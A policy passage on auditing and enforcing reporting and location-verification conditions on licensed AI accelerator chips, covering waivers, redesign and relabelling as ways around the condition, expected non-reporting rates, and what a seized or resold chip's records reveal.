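Reported coverage can look good even after the condition has stopped working, so someone has to check from the first year that it still works. In a private scheme, the independent auditor is the best choice, because the owner may prefer not to know if it has failed.

Waivers are an early warning that enforcement is weakening. Under the June text, the Commerce Department could waive any of the Act's requirements if it found that the requirement placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that it was inconsistent with national security, and that other export powers hadn't dealt with the problem of competing foreign chips. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. By contrast, a private owner could excuse its largest customer in a confidential letter, so the licence should require the auditor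 to publish the number of waivers each year and the number of chips they affect.

Redesigns take longer to detect. If the licensed technology appears in 80 percent of new accelerator models one year and 60 percent two years later, some makers are probably dropping it to avoid the condition, although cost or performance might also explain the fall. Makers could also avoid the condition by relabelling their chips, because both the draft licence and the June text apply only to chips sold or designed for data centres. A sudden rise in large orders for "workstation" cards therefore deserves attention.

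Some chips will always fail to report because they are broken, in storage or cut off by a network fault. If 5 percent don't report in a typical month, an owner with 10,000 accelerators should have about 500 that don't. If 2,000 stop reporting, the owner has to explain the other 1,500. An inspector can then visit and challenge a random sample of them, without relying on labels. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, the defendants in one smuggling case allegedly used hair dryers to remove labels and stick them on other machines.

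The most serious sign is a chip that turns up where no report placed it, perhaps in a customs seizure or on a resale site. What it means depends on the chip's records. If the chip predates the condition, the condition didn't cover it. If it stopped reporting eight months earlier and nobody asked why, the reporting worked but the follow-up failed. But if its key was still reporting from Malaysia that week, someone has copied the key or defeated the location check, and the recipient can't rely on reports from any chip of that model until the maker finds out how.
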